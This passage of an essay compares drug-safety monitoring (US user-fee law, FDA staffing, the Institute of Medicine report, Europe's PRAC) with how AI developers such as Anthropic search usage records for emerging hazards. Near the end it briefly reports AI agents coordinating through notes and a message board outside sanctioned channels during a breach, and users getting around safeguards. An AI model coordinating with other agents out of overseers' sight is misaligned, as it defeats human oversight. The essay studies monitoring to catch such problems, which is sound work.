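The safety office was also understaffed, largely because of a law meant to speed up approvals. In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to decide on a new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for agreeing to targets for faster reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008) traces how Congress widened the permitted uses of the fees each time it renewed the law.

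| Year | What the fees could pay for |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Reviewing applications |
| 1997 | Also advising companies from the first tests in people |
| 2002 | Also safety monitoring for up to three years after approval, for drugs approved after October 1, 2002 |
| 2007 | Also safety monitoring for as long as a drug is on sale, with $225 million more over five years |

So for ten years the FDA could not spend any of these fees on monitoring drugs after approval. This changed only modestly in 2002. HHS (2002), the department that includes the FDA, put the amount for safety monitoring at $70 million of the $1.2 billion in fees over five years, just under 6%. That September, GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) reported that companies had withdrawn a higher share of drugs for safety reasons since the fee law began. The size of the increase depended on the years compared, so it is weak evidence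 that faster reviews let more unsafe drugs through. It is a better argument for monitoring, which was GAO's conclusion.

The law also protected public funding for drug reviews, which made matters worse for the safety office. To stop Congress from using the fees as an excuse to cut that funding, the law allowed the FDA to collect them only if public spending on reviews stayed at its earlier level, adjusted for inflation. Managers therefore had to protect reviews, and other work received a shrinking share of the agency's budget. Between 1996 and 2004, the number of review staff paid from fees rose from 600 to 1,320, while the Office of Drug Safety grew from 52 people to 90, according to the National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*. The number of fee-funded reviewers for every person in the safety office therefore rose from about 11.5 to nearly 15.

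Exploration would be just as exposed at an AI developer that guaranteed resources only for tests of its tracked risks.

### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

Amid growing public concern about what the National Academies call "Vioxx-like events", the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to examine the whole system. The Institute's committee released its findings in September 2006, and the published version is *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007). The report made 25 recommendations, including that the safety office share authority with the Office of New Drugs over safety decisions after approval. It also called for substantially more money and staff.

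The committee preferred taxes to fees as the source of that money. In 2006 companies' fees supplied 42.5% of the FDA drug centre's budget, and some staff worried that this obliged them to please the industry. Others said that the source of their salaries made no difference to their work. The committee was more troubled by the restrictions on how the FDA could spend the fees than by targets for speed. If Congress would not pay, one alternative was a ten-cent charge on each prescription. This would have raised more than $100 million a year, though patients would ultimately have paid it.

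Even this committee could not find out what the FDA thought it needed, because American agencies by convention do not publicly ask for more than the president's budget includes for them.

The FDA responded in early 2007 with plans to give safety staff a clear role in approvals, requests for further studies and label changes, and to put a senior safety manager in each review office, Formulary Watch reported. The agency said its plans adopted most of the recommendations, but it was counting 18 changes it had recently begun, and Citeline's *FDA's Selective Response to the IoM Drug Safety Report* found that these differed in several respects from what the committee had in mind. The agency also blamed a lack of funds for its delay in giving the safety office more responsibility. GAO disagreed and thought the FDA needed a deadline, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough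 To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*. GAO had the stronger argument, because transferring authority costs much less than hiring staff.

Later that year, Congress allowed the fees to be spent on monitoring drugs for as long as they were on the market. It also gave the FDA new powers over drugs already on sale, including the power to order safety studies and label changes. The Institute of Medicine's committee had said that a separate safety centre might become necessary if milder reforms failed, but nobody created one, and the safety staff remained inside the drug centre.

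The fees still depend on regular negotiation with the companies that pay them. The current law expires on September 30, 2027, and the FDA, industry and patient groups are already discussing its replacement, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026). Renewing the law every five years lets Congress correct mistakes, as it did in 2002 and 2007, but companies can also use the negotiations to press for terms that suit them. Most of them care more about fast approvals than about a larger safety office.

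### Europe's separate safety committee

The EU set up the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) in 2012 as a separate committee from the one that recommends medicines for approval. A scientist who suspects a problem with a drug can therefore report it to people who did not recommend the drug. PRAC can also demand data from companies directly.

PRAC is only partly separate from the approval committee, which is asked to endorse PRAC's recommendations to change the terms on which an EU-wide medicine is sold. But EMA publishes all of PRAC's recommendations on signals, so the approval committee could not suppress one unnoticed. Graham had no such outlet inside the FDA and ended up testifying before the Senate.

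In Europe, companies also pay the EMA fees for pharmacovigilance, which creates the same dependence on industry money that worried some FDA staff. But these fees fund the monitoring, whereas the American fees at first could not be spent on it.

Citeline reports that in its first six years the committee's system handled 26,000 potential signals and produced 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes. EMA officials considered this a good performance. The committee's work led to changes, but the figures don't measure whether it found harms sooner than the FDA did or how many it missed. A fair test would need to follow the same drugs through both systems.

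### How Anthropic searches conversations for surprises

AI developers do not have a EudraVigilance, but they do have records of what people ask their models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in those records without employees reading individual conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task, and leaves out private details.
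2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. A model looks at samples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Software arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts explore on a map.

For most research, the system also discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description includes private information. Safety investigators can see small groups and trace them to individual accounts, but only a few authorised staff have this access.

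Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, no group that reached analysts contained private information, though *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since challenged the strength of Clio's privacy protections. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about 0.05 cents each.

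Like the sensitivity figure for the English health scanners, the 94% measures only how well the system sorts known material. A better test would hide a few strange and harmful patterns in a large set of ordinary conversations and check whether analysts notice them without being warned.

In real use, Clio found things that other tools had missed, including a network of accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so the network could be detected only from the pattern across accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to watch for unforeseen problems after it released a new version of Claude in October 2024 that could operate a computer. It did the same before that year's American elections. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules forbid.

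Clio also helped Anthropic check its existing filters. The filters often missed sexually explicit content when users asked for it to be translated, and they sometimes wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But Anthropic already prohibited spam, explicit content and campaigning, and Tamkin and colleagues do not describe a new kind of harm among their safety cases.

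### Calculating a ratio from conversations

To look for topics that were unusually common in Japanese or Spanish, Tamkin and colleagues divided the language's share of a group of conversations by its share of all conversations. This calculation closely resembles the proportional reporting ratio, and a developer could use the same idea to search for hazards in a new model.

Suppose a company releases a model that can make purchases. In the first month, 40 of its 200,000 conversations fall into a group in which users ask how to reverse payments they never approved. For older models the figure is 50 in 1,000,000. The ratio is

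(40/200,000) ÷ (50/1,000,000) = 4

which would justify an investigation. The developer also knows something that a medicines regulator cannot learn from spontaneous reports, namely how much people used the product. It can say that the problem came up in one conversation in 5,000.

Rare hazards are harder to find. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a new danger, a sample of a million would contain only about ten. With a minimum group size of 50, Clio would discard those ten even if it grouped them perfectly. Safety investigators can remove the minimum, but Clio may still put the ten conversations in a larger group about something else. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is of no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A medicines regulator, in contrast, can open an investigation based on one doctor's careful account of one patient.

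### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights, according to an update to its *Clio* (2024). That spring, Anthropic had let three outside groups use the system, each on roughly 250,000 conversations, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The Societal Impacts team, now part of the Anthropic Institute, ran the pilot.

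The outside groups chose their own questions, and their contracts let them publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. A Stanford laboratory found that in more than half of conversations, people handed Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. A group at Oxford studied how users felt, and METR estimated how much time coding agents saved.

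Stanford's result is a good example of what outsiders can add, since a new hazard is more likely to matter where people rely on a model for serious decisions. But none of the three projects was a search for new hazards. Researchers who choose their own topics may not choose that one, so a company that wants the search done would have to ask for it.

The pilot also showed how mistakes can go unnoticed. Researchers wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check, whereas medicines assessors can go back to the individual case reports. The groups practised on a public set of conversations, but people in that set used AI more casually, so some questions that worked well there failed on conversations from Claude's users.

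In each study, Anthropic altered or removed some categories, fewer than 5%, because they described how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which ones. Its standard practice is to pass evidence of rule-breaking to its Safeguards team, but it has not announced a route for worrying findings that don't involve rule-breaking.

### What AI lacks

Regulators and companies code drug reactions with a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, so reports of liver failure from doctors in different countries can be counted together even if the doctors describe it in different words. AI has no agreed list of adverse events. One engineer might record "agents leaving each other notes" and another "unauthorised coordination", and a search for either phrase would miss the other record. Clustering records by meaning partly solves this, and it avoids forcing a new event into the nearest existing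 term. But two companies would need to pool their records before anyone could count events across both.

AI developers have little obligation to report suspected harms. Drug companies must report serious suspected reactions to EudraVigilance within 15 days, and other suspected reactions in the European Economic Area within 90. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but only after something serious has happened, whereas drug companies must report on suspicion alone. There is also no common reporting duty for AI developers across countries.

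AI models also change faster than medicines. A tablet contains the same substance for decades, so reports can accumulate. A developer may replace a model within months, and the same model behaves differently with new instructions or tools. If twelve reports of one problem are spread evenly over four versions, each version has only three. Medicines regulators can treat related products as a class, which is a partial solution. In 2025, for example, PRAC considered two possible side effects across a group of cancer immunotherapies. AI analysts could likewise combine reports on versions that share most of their training, though they would risk missing a fault that only the newest version has.

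The largest gap is harm that no user would report. Patients usually know that something is wrong, even if they don't know the cause, but someone who uses a model to commit fraud is satisfied with it, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The Hugging Face breach left no customer conversations for a system like Clio to group. A developer would have to apply the same kind of analysis to its own AI agents' logs, and give its engineers somewhere to report suspicions they cannot yet explain.

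An AI developer would need to shorten Europe's timetable. If the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in late May had filed a signal that day under the medicines procedure, an official could have taken until late June just to confirm it. The developer would then have had two months to supply data and the committee another 60 days to assess them, and the breach would have been over long before they finished. The three-day emergency route would have been fast enough only if somebody had already understood that the message board might be a major problem. A developer could keep the European sequence but give a named reviewer one week to accept a signal or decline it in writing.
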